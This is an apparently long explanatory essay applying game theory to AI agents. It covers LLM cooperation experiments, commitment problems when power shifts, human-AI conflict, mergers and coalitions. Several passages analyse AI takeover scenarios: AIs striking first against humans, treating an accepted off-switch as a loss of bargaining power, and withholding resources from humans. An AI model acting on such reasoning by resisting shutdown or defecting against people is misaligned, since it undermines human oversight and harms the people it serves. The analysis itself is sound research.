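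GPT-4 was just as unforgiving when the researchers changed the order and names of the options and described the payoffs as dollars or coins. But when they told it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it began to cooperate again in round 3. This fits the case of the unreliable log, where agents do better by forgiving. When they told GPT-4 that the other player would defect once and then always cooperate, it defected in every round, which earned it the most points.

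*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) reports that in earlier studies, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 barely changed their behaviour when the chance of another round changed. Newer models respond more. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), self-interested agents decide whether to give up some of their own payoff to help others, and they learn about each other's reputations through gossip. The study tested discount factors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99, and most models, especially those designed for reasoning, cooperated more when a higher factor gave future payoffs more weight.

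Anwar and Georgalos ran an experiment with 234 people, most of whom played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against GPT-5.2. Each round had an 80% chance of leading to another. Mutual cooperation paid each player 30, mutual defection paid each 17, and a lone defector got 37 while the other player got nothing. With these payoffs, permanent punishment would sustain cooperation whenever the chance of another round, δ, is above (37 − 30)/(37 − 17) = 0.35.

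Without communication, people cooperated with the AI in 49% of rounds. A chat before the first round raised this to 84%, and a chat before every round raised it to 85%. δ was 0.8 in all these versions, so a long enough future wasn't sufficient by itself. The players also needed to expect the same stable pattern, which a single conversation was enough to achieve.

GPT-5.2 mostly played tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. It rarely defected first but punished for longer than people did. People nearly always kept their promises to cooperate, but carried out only about half of their threats to punish. With a chat before every round, people cooperated about 8 percentage points less with another person than with the AI, though this gap was no longer clear in the last few games.

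Experimenters have to be careful about whether they tell the models when the game will end. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models played the game with the same payoffs as A and B and could send each other messages. Cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% through round 15. Nobody had told the models that the game would last at most 15 rounds, so cooperating could have been rational. An earlier version of the paper wrongly described this maximum as known, in which case selfish players should have defected throughout.

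Tewolde and colleagues found that all six of their models defected when they played a game only once, and that repeating the game helped. But cooperation based on repetition fell drastically when a model's partners varied, which may be why contracts and mediators worked better in their tests. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), none of the five small open models cooperated at the human rate, either with a fixed partner or when told that their partner would keep changing.

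*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the widest comparison, testing 25 models on 38 games. Its ten-round prisoner's dilemma also used the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the prompt stated the number of rounds. Cooperation in that game ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | Cooperates after the other cooperated | Cooperates after the other defected |
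|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

Opus and Gemini both reward cooperation and punish defection, so cheating them in the middle of a game is a bad idea. Llama does the reverse, so a selfish partner would learn to defect against it.

The models differed most in the last round of the cooperation games, when punishment is no longer possible. Opus 4.6 cooperated 56.9% of the time, compared with the 10% to 20% typical of people. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9 and never in round 10. An agent like that can be reliable for months and then keep the final payment. Affonso suggests that the Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that they may not have reasoned backwards from the last round.

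The overall cooperation rates are not directly comparable, because the models faced different opponents. The nine frontier models, including Opus, played only against scripted opponents, once for each opponent and game. The 16 others, including GPT-5 Nano, also played each other. A model that copies its opponent will cooperate often with cooperators and rarely with defectors, so its average depends heavily on which opponents it faced. The figures for behaviour after each kind of move depend less on the mix of opponents.

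Cooperation rates also changed sharply between versions of the same company's models. GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3% of the time and GPT-5 Mini 6.3%, while Google's models went from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. So an operator that upgrades its purchasing agent may keep its account and good record while the new agent behaves quite differently. Its partners would have to treat the upgraded agent as a newcomer, but they might not know about the upgrade.

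## What happens to an agreement when one party grows stronger?

An agreement that nobody enforces can break down when one party grows stronger. That party may keep its promises while it is weak but have no reason to keep them once it is strong. The other party can foresee this and may prefer to fight while it is still the stronger of the two.

### Why fighting needs an explanation

Political scientists have mostly studied this problem in wars between states. Suppose A and B dispute something worth 1, B would win a fight with probability 0.9, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. B expects 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from a fight and A expects 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. Both would do better with a peaceful split that gives B 0.9 and A 0.1. Some such split always exists because fighting leaves the two sides with less in total. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, therefore asked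 what stops rational leaders from agreeing on one.

Two sides may fight even when both would prefer a deal. One reason is private information. Each side knows its own strength best and gains by exaggerating it, much as a buyer gains by understating what a machine is worth to it. The other main reason is a commitment problem, in which the deal fails because one side will have reason to break it. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. Expecting to meet again doesn't help, because whoever is killed can't retaliate.

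### Fighting now or settling for less later

Suppose A and B divide a benefit worth 1 in each of two periods. A fight gives the winner everything that remains and reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. B would win with probability 0.9 in the first period but only 0.3 in the second, because A is growing stronger.

If B fights now, it expects 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.7. If B waits, A can give it at most all of today's flow, worth 1. In the second period, A could expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from fighting, so it won't accept less, and B gets at most 0.4. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.4 to B, so B fights now, and A can expect 0.1.

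If B got 1.8 over the two periods and A got 0.2, each would be 0.1 better off than if they fought. But B would have to receive at least 0.8 of that 1.8 in the second period, which would leave A with at most 0.2 when it could get 0.6 by fighting. A may sincerely intend to honour such a deal, but B has no reason to rely on it.

B's decision depends on how far its chances will fall.

| B's later chance of winning | What A can secure later | Most B can get by waiting | B's best choice |
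|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.8 | wait, if later terms are good enough |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.7 | either |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.4 | fight now |

Even in the top row, peace depends on how A and B will bargain later. A might offer B only 0.6 at that point, because that is what B could get by fighting then. Waiting would then be worth 1.6 to B, less than fighting now, so B would fight now. Peace holds if B expects at least 0.7 from the later bargain.

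Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general condition. Let V be the value of everything the two sides will divide from now on, M_A and M_B what each can secure by fighting now, and M_A′ what A can secure by fighting next period. With a discount factor of δ, bargaining breaks down if

δ·M_A′ − M_A > V − (M_A + M_B).

The left side is the growth in A's power, measured by what A can secure. The right side is the surplus from avoiding a fight now. In the example, with δ = 1, A's power grows by 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, which exceeds the surplus of 2 − 1.8 = 0.2, so B fights. If B's later chance is 0.7, A's power grows by only 0.1 and peace is possible. In other words, B fights if everything A can hand over today and credibly promise for later is worth less to B than a fight.

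Agreements are more fragile when a fight would destroy less. Powell shows that if the relationship has no fixed end, both sides are very patient, and a fight destroys a fraction d of what they are dividing, B attacks when A's chance of winning is about to jump by more than d/(1 − d). This threshold is 25 percentage points if a fight destroys 20%, but just over 5 points if it destroys 5%. Software agents that can restore themselves from backups might lose little in a fight, so even a modest shift in power could make them attack.

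Fearon points out that a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect the rival to attack. Before the First World War, German and Austrian leaders worried that a more powerful Russia would pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans, which might destabilise Austria-Hungary. Russia could have promised to hold back, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the war by itself, since German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would back down, but it probably made them more willing to risk war.

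Power can also shift within a single move if attacking first is a big advantage. Suppose whichever side attacks first wins with probability 0.7, and each side loses 0.1 of the disputed flow by fighting. A and B will then each refrain from attacking only if they get at least 0.6 of the flow, and no division gives both that much. Powell treats this as the same problem, because a side that chooses to talk gives its rival the chance to strike first.

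### Settling a war with dice

Two sides could avoid the cost of a war by drawing lots with the same odds. Dai gave an example in an online discussion about cooperation between AIs. Suppose country A would have a 90% chance of conquering country B, and a war would cost each side $1 trillion. They could instead roll a ten-sided die, with B surrendering on nine of the ten numbers, and each would save $1 trillion.

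This works only if someone enforces the result. If A loses the roll, it can still go to war and win with probability 0.9. That would raise B's chance of being taken over from 0.9 to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so B would be worse off for having agreed to roll.

Whether A breaks the agreement depends on what control of B is worth. After losing the roll, A gains from attacking if 90% of that value exceeds $1 trillion, which happens when the value is above about $1.1 trillion. If B's independence is worth the same amount to B, B gains from resisting after a loss only if 10% of the value exceeds $1 trillion, which requires a value above $10 trillion. At $5 trillion, A would ignore the die but B would respect it. At $20 trillion, both would ignore it, so they would go to war whichever side lost the roll.

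B could instead surrender without rolling and accept compensation for the 10% chance it gives up. But once A controls B, A can seize all of B's property, including the compensation.

Powell uses the same kind of lottery to argue that wars over things nobody can divide, such as a holy site, result from commitment problems. Two sides that can't split a prize could draw lots for it, but they have no way to make the loser comply. He compares this to settling a lawsuit by arbitration, which saves money only if the loser can't go to court afterwards. The paperclip and staple AIs had the same problem with their coin toss.

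### Shares in a growing partner

A share gains value as the partner grows, but it protects the weaker side only if the partner honours it. In the two-period case, B needs at least 0.7 from the second period to refrain from fighting, so A could give it a 70% share of that period's flow. A would then keep only 0.3, when it could get 0.6 by cancelling the share and fighting. Without outside help, A therefore honours a share of at most 40%, which gives B the same 0.4 it could have bargained for without one.

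Growth also increases the temptation to cancel an agreement, so the penalty for cancelling has to grow too. Suppose B owns 10% of a company that A runs, and A would face a penalty of 50 for cancelling that stake. When the company earns 100 a year, A would gain 10 a year by cancelling and would need five years to make up the penalty. When it earns 10,000 a year, A would gain 1,000 in the first year, which is 20 times the penalty.

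A can reduce the value of B's stake without openly seizing it. If A issues as many new shares as already exist and keeps them all, B's 10% becomes 5%. A could also move the profitable work to another company in which B owns nothing. Company law restricts both, and courts can force today's companies to comply. Google can therefore rely on its shares in Anthropic even though they generally carry no votes. It couldn't if Anthropic became powerful enough to ignore the courts.

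Hanson hopes that people could live on what they own in a world of far more capable robots, but this faces the same difficulty. Shares in robot companies might make their owners very rich, as long as the robots or their law still recognise the owners' claims.

### Protecting the declining side in advance

A can pay B more before A grows stronger. In the two-period case, all of today's flow plus the most A will honour later comes to 1.4, 0.3 less than B can get by fighting. If A has savings of 0.3, or can borrow it from an outsider, it can pay B now and avoid a fight. But A must be unable to take the payment back once it is strong. If A borrows, the lender faces a similar problem, because it has to collect from A after A has grown stronger.

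Sometimes A grows stronger because of what B hands over. In 1939, the Soviet Union demanded a few small Finnish islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. Finland refused, partly because it expected him to use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Fearon later showed, in a model that Powell discusses, that small steps can prevent this kind of war. As long as each concession changes the odds of winning a war only slightly, A can keep demanding a little more and B never does better by fighting, so B may lose a great deal of land without a war. But B may fight rather than give up something that greatly changes the odds, such as a mountain pass.

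A might also limit its own growth. If A grows only until B's later chance of winning is 0.6, B can get 1.7 by waiting, and A keeps 0.3 instead of the 0.1 it would expect from a war. So A has a selfish reason to accept the limit or hand some of its new strength to B. European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains, which Fearon interprets as a way to give the rivals less reason to attack.

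The limit is another promise that A may want to break. For as long as the limit applies, B has to check that A isn't secretly growing. Powell adds that permanent vigilance can itself be a reason to fight. In 1953, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or some form of dictatorship. If a guard costs 0.1 a period and δ is 0.95, guarding forever costs 2 in today's terms. A side that can end the threat for less may prefer to attack even if the balance of power never changes.

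B could also try to make its later threats more believable. Fearon notes that B wouldn't need to fight now if it could commit to fighting later rather than accepting worse terms. For example, B could install a machine that destroys the whole second-period flow unless B receives 0.8 of it. A would then get 0.2 by handing over B's share and nothing by refusing. This works only if A can't disable the machine after growing stronger, and it creates the risk that an accident destroys the whole flow for both.

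An outside guarantor can deter A from breaking the agreement by threatening to punish a breach. If B is to get 0.7 in the second period, A gains 0.3 by breaking the agreement, so the penalty must be at least 0.3. The guarantor must also stay strong enough to impose it after A has grown. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on LessWrong, applies this to countries racing to build superintelligence. It estimates a more than 50% chance that a country which builds superintelligence alone will gain a decisive advantage over all others. The rest of the world could no longer punish a country with that advantage for breaking earlier treaties.

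Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, are less sure that such an advantage is possible. They ask how the United States could reassure rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A public promise could make a later breach embarrassing, but embarrassment may matter little compared with the gains from dominance. An aggressive government could make the same promise and break it once it had the advantage. Leaders also change, so a promise made today may not show what a later government will want.

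Patell and Guest are more hopeful when rivals are uncertain. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would use it to destroy other countries. If the rival gives each of these a 50% chance, assuming the ones before it come true, it puts its chance of being destroyed at 12.5%. Reassurance that lowers only the last figure to 20% would reduce the total to 5%, which may be enough to make a preventive war not worth the risk. They also suggest steps that would make an attack difficult or impossible, rather than just damaging to the attacker. One is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how AI models behave. This would bind a government only if it couldn't retrain or replace the models.

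### Merging before the balance shifts

Merging early avoids some of these problems, because a successor that already controls everything has no stronger parent to defy it. In the two-period case, A and B could build a successor today that gives B 1.8 and A 0.2. If both have logarithmic utility in each period, the successor produces this division by giving B's utility a weight of 0.9 and A's a weight of 0.1. A's later growth doesn't matter, because whatever would have made A stronger now belongs to the successor.

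A must agree to these weights before it grows, although it would get at least 0.6 from the second period alone if B let it grow. A accepts only if it believes B would otherwise attack. If B can't attack, perhaps because it doesn't know where A's machines are, A will wait and merge later on better terms.

The parties may find it easier to agree while neither knows which will pull ahead. Suppose each has a 50% chance of ending up with everything. A merger that splits the resources evenly leaves each party's expected share the same and removes the risk, so agents with diminishing returns to wealth would both prefer it. Once one learns that it will probably win, it has less reason to agree.

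Fixed weights are also hard to choose when the agents still have much to learn. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes agents that make partial commitments early but wait to commit to a complete program until they know more. A and B might first promise not to attack each other, then settle the weights later. But A may grow stronger while they wait, and it could then demand more. They could instead agree on a rule for changing the weights. Critch and Russell's rule, for example, gives more weight to the agent whose predictions are more accurate, but that agent may not be the one that would win a fight.

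### Does a better AI model mean more bargaining power?

These calculations all assume that each side's chance of winning is known. People usually compare AI systems by their test scores, which are a poor guide to those chances. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein points out that there is no obvious way to convert a percentage of correct answers into a chance of winning a conflict. Tests may also be flawed, and an AI can behave unpredictably in situations unlike the ones it was tested in.

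The speed at which models improve doesn't show how quickly power shifts between their developers. Suppose developer A's model can finish tasks that take a person two hours, developer B's can finish tasks that take one hour, and both figures double every four months. After a year, they are 16 hours and 8 hours. The gap has grown from one hour to eight, but B is still four months behind. If B's figure doubles every six months instead, it reaches only 4 hours, and A's figure goes from twice B's to four times B's.

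Knowing that A has a better model than B doesn't show how well each could do without a deal. If A rents its computers from B, B can cut off A's access, so the better model may not give A much bargaining power. If A has its own chips and could use its model to disable B's, a much smaller lead might be decisive. Outsiders can estimate the size of a data centre from satellite images, but the LessWrong essay on war notes that it is far harder to tell which algorithms run inside it. A developer may also keep its best models for internal use.

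A temporary lead is less dangerous to others. Patell and Guest note that a rival expecting to catch up needs an agreement to last only until it does. If the leader changes often, each developer may also want rules that protect whoever is behind, because it could soon be behind too.

### Conflict between humans and AI

Goldstein applies this theory to AIs that have roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours. Humans are the declining side because AIs may keep improving as developers use more data and computing power, may suddenly gain new abilities, and could speed up their own development. A large jump is especially dangerous because humans might want to attack before it happens, and the AIs, expecting this, might attack first.

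Some of the most obvious compromises between humans and AIs would shift power. If an agreement lets the AIs improve themselves a little, they become a little stronger and can ask for more. If the AIs accept an off-switch, they give humans the means to defeat them in any later dispute. Goldstein compares this to bargaining over the Golan Heights, where the disputed land gives its holder a military advantage.

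He recommends slowing the growth of AI capabilities and preventing AIs from improving other AIs. More trade would also help, since each side would lose more in a war. But the earlier calculation of how many trades make peace worth more than attacking used a fixed gain from an attack. If an AI would gain 5,000 by attacking this year and 10,000 next year, enough trade to keep the peace now may not be enough later. Salib and Goldstein say that catastrophic conflict could still arise even with contract and property rights.

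Humans and AIs might also find it hard to limit a war once it began. Armies sometimes spare enemy civilians so that the enemy will spare theirs, but AIs may have no civilians or cities for humans to spare in return. Goldstein suggests giving AIs a territory of their own, perhaps Antarctica, so that both sides would have a border to respect. This could reduce the chance of total war, but it would also give the AIs a base from which to grow.

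One LessWrong reader of *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* doubted that humans and AIs would form two unified parties. Goldstein answered that his argument requires only one AI, or several acting together, with enough power to compete with human states. Another reader doubted that there is a wide range of capabilities in which AIs are roughly comparable to people. If AIs pass through this range quickly, power shifts more abruptly and there is little time to reach an agreement. A third compared a dangerous AI to a hurricane, which nobody can negotiate with. Bargaining theory wouldn't apply to such an AI, but it could still apply to the people deciding whether to build it.

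Divisions within a country can make war more likely. Powell describes a government that can gain from a war even though its country would do better by settling. Suppose a country would get half of the disputed resources by settling. A war would destroy 20% of the resources, and the country would win the rest with probability 0.6, so it expects 0.48 from fighting. The faction in power takes 80% of whatever the country gets, and the faction out of power gets 20%. If the rulers would keep power with probability 0.5 after a settlement and 0.9 after a victory, they expect 0.25 from settling and about 0.36 from war. The other country would give up at most 0.68 to avoid a war, and even this would bring the rulers only 0.34. An AI company whose managers expected to lose control under a settlement might reject it for the same reason.

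### A peace that leaves humans worse off

Avoiding war doesn't guarantee humans a good deal. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) compares what humans get from an agreement with what they had before AI existed. Bargaining guarantees them only what they would get without a deal. If a conflict would leave humans with only 20% of what they had, they may accept a peaceful deal that leaves them with little more than that.

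In Mohseni's model, humans and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, so that humans need only a fifth of them to live as well as before. If the AI doesn't care about humans and a conflict would cost it nothing, it will give them that fifth only if it gains more from their help. An AI that would be 60% as productive without humans does better by keeping 80% of the resources and their help. One that would be 90% as productive does better by keeping everything. (This assumes that a fifth is enough to sustain the human labour and infrastructure the AI uses.)

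Once the AI is fully independent, humans can still bargain if they can harm it. To secure their fifth, they must be able to destroy more than a fifth of what it could produce. Being able to destroy 30 units is enough when the AI can produce 100, but not when it can produce 1,000. Mohseni concludes that an AI that neither needs nor fears humans will leave them as well off as before only if it cares about them enough. Even then, less caring versions of the AI might keep more resources and spread, unless someone reliably penalises them.

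The result depends on whether the AI's output grows faster than the productivity of resources held by humans. If both grow tenfold, humans need only a fiftieth of the resources. A deal giving them that share would then be possible if they could destroy 30 units out of 1,000. Mohseni assumes, rather than proves, that human leverage eventually runs out.

Mohseni also cites the writer Matthew Barnett, who takes the opposite view that an AI no longer dependent on humans has less reason to harm them. For a very rich AI, a small human share might not be worth a war. But if the AI can always use more land and energy, that share becomes more valuable to it as it grows more productive, and may also become easier to take.

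## What stability do separate agents give up by not merging?

Two agents that can sign any contract and have no secrets from each other have little reason to pass up a gain from cooperating, since neither has anyone else to cooperate with. With three agents, any two can make a deal that excludes the third. Separate agents may then keep switching partners, which merged agents can't do.

### Three agents who share one point

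Economists use a concept called the core to judge whether a group will hold together. A division of the group's gain is in the core if no subgroup could leave and make all its members better off.

Suppose agents A, B and C can earn 1 point together, any two of them can also earn 1 point, and an agent alone earns nothing. They agree to take a third each. A and B then leave and take half each. C, who now has nothing, offers B 0.6 to switch and keeps 0.4. That leaves A with nothing, so A offers C half, and so on.

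No division of the point keeps every pair from leaving. A and B will stay only if their shares add up to at least 1, and the same is true of the other two pairs. Adding these three conditions counts each share twice, so the three shares would have to total at least 1.5. The agents have only 1 point to divide, so the core is empty.

A penalty for leaving can hold the group together. If each member of a departing pair loses c, the pair has 1 − 2c left. Under an equal split, any two agents have 2/3 between them, so they stay if c is at least 1/6. Unequal splits need a larger penalty. If the shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the two poorer agents together have 0.5 and will leave unless c is at least 0.25.

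If all three agents merge, no separate agent is left that could leave. But while they are still negotiating, any two can merge without the third. A and B might agree on equal weights, C might offer B a better weight, and A might then offer B even more. Hanson's em clans also keep switching coalitions, but a clan that loses can try again next month, while an agent left out of a merger may never get another chance. Each agent therefore has a reason to finish a merger before the others do. This haste is dangerous because the merging agents have only one chance to check their successor.

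### Can binding agreements keep a group together?

*Coalition Formation* (Ray and Vohra, 2013) surveys theories of how groups form when members can enforce any agreement they make. Even then, the group that forms may not be the one that earns the most.

Equal sharing can make a group smaller than the one that would earn the most. Suppose three agents earn 1.2 together and any pair earns 1. One agent, chosen at random as organiser, picks its partners, and the group must divide its earnings equally. The organiser gets 0.4 if it includes everyone and 0.5 if it picks one partner, so it leaves the third agent out and total earnings are 0.2 lower. If the group had to divide only half of its earnings equally and the organiser kept the rest, the organiser would get 0.8 from the full group and 0.75 from a pair, so it would include everyone.

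The waste may be temporary if the agents can renegotiate. Once a binding agreement gives A and B 0.5 each, they can safely bring in C, because C can no longer lure one of them away without the other's consent. If the pair and C split the extra 0.2 equally, A and B end up with 0.55 each and C with 0.1. All three now cooperate, but C gets less because it joined last.

An agent may also stay out on purpose. Suppose three agents can share the cost of a common defence. If all take part, each gets 12. If one stays out, the defence still protects it and it gets 16, while the other two get 7 each. If nobody cooperates, each gets 6. When agreements are permanent, one agent stays out and the other two sign with each other, since 7 is better than 6. The three agents then get a total of 30 instead of 36.

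If the two can cancel their agreement, they may do so and refuse to cooperate until all three sign. An agent that expects this will join at the start. The two may instead pay the third agent to join, which rewards whichever agent holds out first. The third agent will want more than 16, perhaps 17, which leaves 9.5 for each of the others.

If agreements instead expire after each period, an agent that walks out gets 16 now and 6 in the next period, when the others stop cooperating too. All three then sign again. An agent that stays gets 12 in both periods, so it stays if 12 + 12δ is at least 16 + 6δ, which requires a discount factor δ of at least two thirds. But if walking out brought 19 instead of 16, an agent would leave however patient it was. Ray and Vohra show that the group would then form, break up and form again forever, with each agent getting 9.67 a period on average. A merged agent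 with equal weights would secure 12 a period for each of them.

However, merging doesn't remove the reason to hold out. If A and B merge and keep up the defence, C is still protected without contributing. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay about deals made before a period of very rapid AI progress, notes that any party to a collective deal can hold out for better terms and that negotiating gets harder as the number of parties grows.

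Binding agreements can also keep agents in a bad arrangement. In another of Ray and Vohra's examples, each of three agents gets 6 a period on its own. If A forms a partnership with B or C, the partners get 5 each and the third agent gets nothing. If B and C become partners, they get 10 each and A gets nothing. A and B signed a partnership agreement when they expected it to go better. All three agents would now gain from cancelling it and working alone, but A refuses because B and C would then become partners. B and C would together gain 15 a period by doing so, so they can pay A a little over 5 a period to release B.

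Payments like this can invite extortion. Suppose A, B and C get 6 each if all stand alone, while any partnership between two of them gives its members 5 each and the outsider nothing. If A and B form a partnership anyway, they lose 1 each per period but C loses 6, so C will pay them to dissolve it. Another pair can then do the same. The economists Gomes and Jehiel showed that the best outcome may never last under these conditions. C should therefore pay only if A and B also give up the right to form another partnership without C's consent.

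### How long do agreements last in practice?

No court enforces military alliances between states, so these alliances offer some evidence of how well separate parties keep their promises. *Premature Alliance Termination* (Leeds and Savun, 2006) studied 304 alliances between pairs of states, signed between 1816 and 1989. Of these, 34% ended because a member violated the agreement, 25% because the members replaced it with a new one, 16% because the alliance had served its purpose, and 11% because an outside power conquered a member.

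An agreement can therefore end without having failed. So can a joint venture, which is a business that two companies own together. It may close because the partners quarrelled, the project finished, or one partner bought out the other, so its lifespan alone doesn't show whether the partners kept their word.

Leeds and Savun found that alliances were more likely to end early if a member's power had changed since it signed. They expected this whether the member had become stronger or weaker, because a stronger state needs its ally less and a weaker one is less useful to its ally. Alliances were also more likely to end early after a change in a member's political system or when a member found a new ally. Agreements with a fixed term were easier to renegotiate.

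Researchers have also counted how often allies do what they promised once a war begins. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023) reviews these studies. The earliest, from the 1980s, found that states honoured only about a quarter of their alliances. Leeds and colleagues later took account of what each treaty required, since some promise only consultation or neutrality, and found a rate of 74.5% for 1816 to 1945. *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, 2018) extended the period to 2003 and found a rate of 50% overall and 41% for defence pacts.

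These figures probably understate how reliable alliances are, because they leave out alliances that deter attack. Suppose 100 states each have one ally, and 80 of those allies would fight. Attackers can often tell which ones, so they attack only 10 of the 80 states with reliable allies but 15 of the other 20. Allies would then honour 10 of the 25 alliances tested by war, or 40%, even though 80% of all allies were reliable.

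Storm adds that the studies count an alliance as honoured only if the ally joins the war, which leaves out weapons and other help. By this measure, the United States has not honoured a single alliance since 1945, although most of its alliances have lasted. Treaties can also leave gaps, as when India fought Pakistan in 1971 and the United States had no obligation under a Southeast Asian defence treaty because its commitment covered only communist aggression.

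Shared values may matter less for keeping agreements than one would expect. Leeds and Savun found that democracies were less likely to violate their alliances, but IGCC's *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners* attributes reliability to the strategic situation and to opportunities to break promises. This is weak evidence about agents that share one goal, because two democracies still want different things for themselves.

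None of these records shows how long agreements between AIs would last. AIs might be able to copy themselves, restore earlier versions of themselves and let an ally read their plans line by line, none of which a state can do. These abilities could make their agreements either safer or easier to escape. Company mergers are no better as evidence about merging goals, because the people in the new company still have their own aims. A useful comparison would need agents that had merged their goals and similar agents that had stayed separate.

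### The case for binding early

Agents can agree more easily while neither knows which will pull ahead, and an example from Forethought shows how much they can gain by agreeing early. The United States and China each control 10 units of resources. One will gain a decisive advantage and end up with 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1. Each cares about the order of magnitude of what it gets, so its utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources. At even odds, each expects a utility of (4 + 0)/2 = 2, the same as from a guaranteed 100 units. Agreeing to split the resources equally would give each 5,000.

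The room for a deal shrinks as the winner becomes clearer, so two sides that wait to learn more will have less to bargain over. At even odds, they together need only 200 units to prefer a deal, which leaves 9,800 to bargain over. If one side is 95% likely to win, 3,688 units remain, and at 99%, only 879.

People who bind themselves early may agree to something foolish. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich.

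Forethought favours allowing at least some early deals with safeguards. Each person might be allowed to commit at most, say, 10% of what they will eventually own. The parties could agree that a future AI model may cancel the deal if it finds that they misjudged the terms. Or they could sign for a limited time, as states did in the 1959 Antarctic Treaty, which provided for a review after 30 years. But both sides may race for a stronger position in the last years before the review.

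### The value of being able to leave

Whether A and B should merge or sign a contract depends partly on how likely their plan is to be bad. Suppose a good plan earns them 6 points a year each if they merge, but 5 under a contract because they have to monitor each other. A bad plan earns them nothing either way, but under a contract they can leave after a year and earn 3 a year each on their own.

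With a discount factor of 0.9, a payment every year from now on is worth ten times the yearly amount. If p is the probability that the plan is bad, merging is worth 60(1 − p) to each agent and the contract is worth 50(1 − p) + 27p, so merging is better only if p is below 10/37, or about 27%. This threshold is higher if merging saves more on monitoring and lower if the agents would do better alone.

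A merged agent also has no reason to correct a mistake in its goal. If its parents accidentally left out A's interests, the successor would see any change that helped A at B's expense as a loss. Ngo's worry about the rigidity of a fixed weighted sum is most serious here, because nobody else has the power to change the sum.

The parents could make the merger temporary. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Millidge suggests that AIs might behave like slime moulds, whose cells come together to reproduce and then separate. A and B could build a successor that runs their affairs for a year and then hands everything back. They would have to keep copies of themselves, and the successor would have to want to dissolve on time. They would also need to agree in advance on who gets what at the end, or the contest they avoided by merging would resume when the successor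 dissolves.

Agents can also merge only some of their activities. Forethought gives the example of the European Union, whose members gradually combined their trade policy, competition rules and, in many cases, currencies. One aim was to make the members so dependent on each other that war would become harder to imagine. They kept their own governments, and Britain was able to leave in 2020, though at some cost.

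### Competition between approaches

Separate agents can try different things and copy what works for others. Forethought argues that having even two systems of government lets people compare them, creates some healthy competition and perhaps gives people somewhere else to go. A single ruler could impose narrow values on everyone.

Millidge doubts that competition would make all AIs alike. Plankton compete intensely in a fairly uniform ocean, yet many kinds survive. When one species becomes very common, others gain by specialising against it, which shrinks its advantage. Competition can also produce cooperation, because a group that works together can defeat rivals that fight alone.

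For this to happen, the agents need roughly equal power, gains from working together, and a memory of who broke their word. No agent can be stronger than all the rest combined. Suppose one agent has a strength of 4 and five others have 1 each. The five can restrain it by acting together, but if one of them merges with it, the merged agent has 5 and the rest have only 4. A merger that benefits both its members can remove a protection that everyone else relied on. Millidge thinks that joining the largest mind might eventually become the best choice for each remaining agent, and that there would be no way back from a single mind that controls everything.

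Readers of the talk pointed out that cooperation among AIs needn't include humans, and Millidge agreed. Humans benefit from such cooperation, as from the law among robots that Hanson describes, only if some of the agents have a reason to protect them.

A merged agent could imitate some of this competition. Ray and Vohra note that companies spin off divisions and organisations set up rival research teams. But if the merged agent judges all the teams by the same mistaken goal, it will reward the wrong one. Separate agents can also belong to several groups at once. A might share a data centre with B, insure itself with C and do research with D, so if its partnership with B failed, it would lose only the data centre. If A had fully merged with B, everything it had would depend on their single successor.

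### Surviving someone else's failure

Suppose any agent, merged or not, has a 10% chance of failing, for example because of a hidden flaw. If two separate agents fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1%. Merging them raises the chance of total failure to 10%.

Staying separate makes it more likely that at least one agent survives. That matters to anyone who depends on at least one of them, but it doesn't directly help a selfish A, whose own chance of survival is 90% whether or not it merges. A and B can improve their chances with a contract in which each keeps a backup of the other and restarts it after a failure. If the backups work and don't contain the same flaw, each agent survives unless both fail together, so its chance rises to 99%. A merged agent can keep backups too, but they will all contain any error in its goal.

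Distance may force even a merged agent to divide again. As Millidge points out, signals can't travel faster than light, so larger minds have to think more slowly. A mind that surrounded the Sun might need several minutes for a single thought. If it sent part of itself to Alpha Centauri, getting an answer from that part would take more than eight years, so the distant part would have to act alone. Its goals might gradually change, and the two parts would then need contracts or some other way to deal with each other.

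### Four arrangements compared

The table assumes a full merger of all the parties, with no date for ending it.

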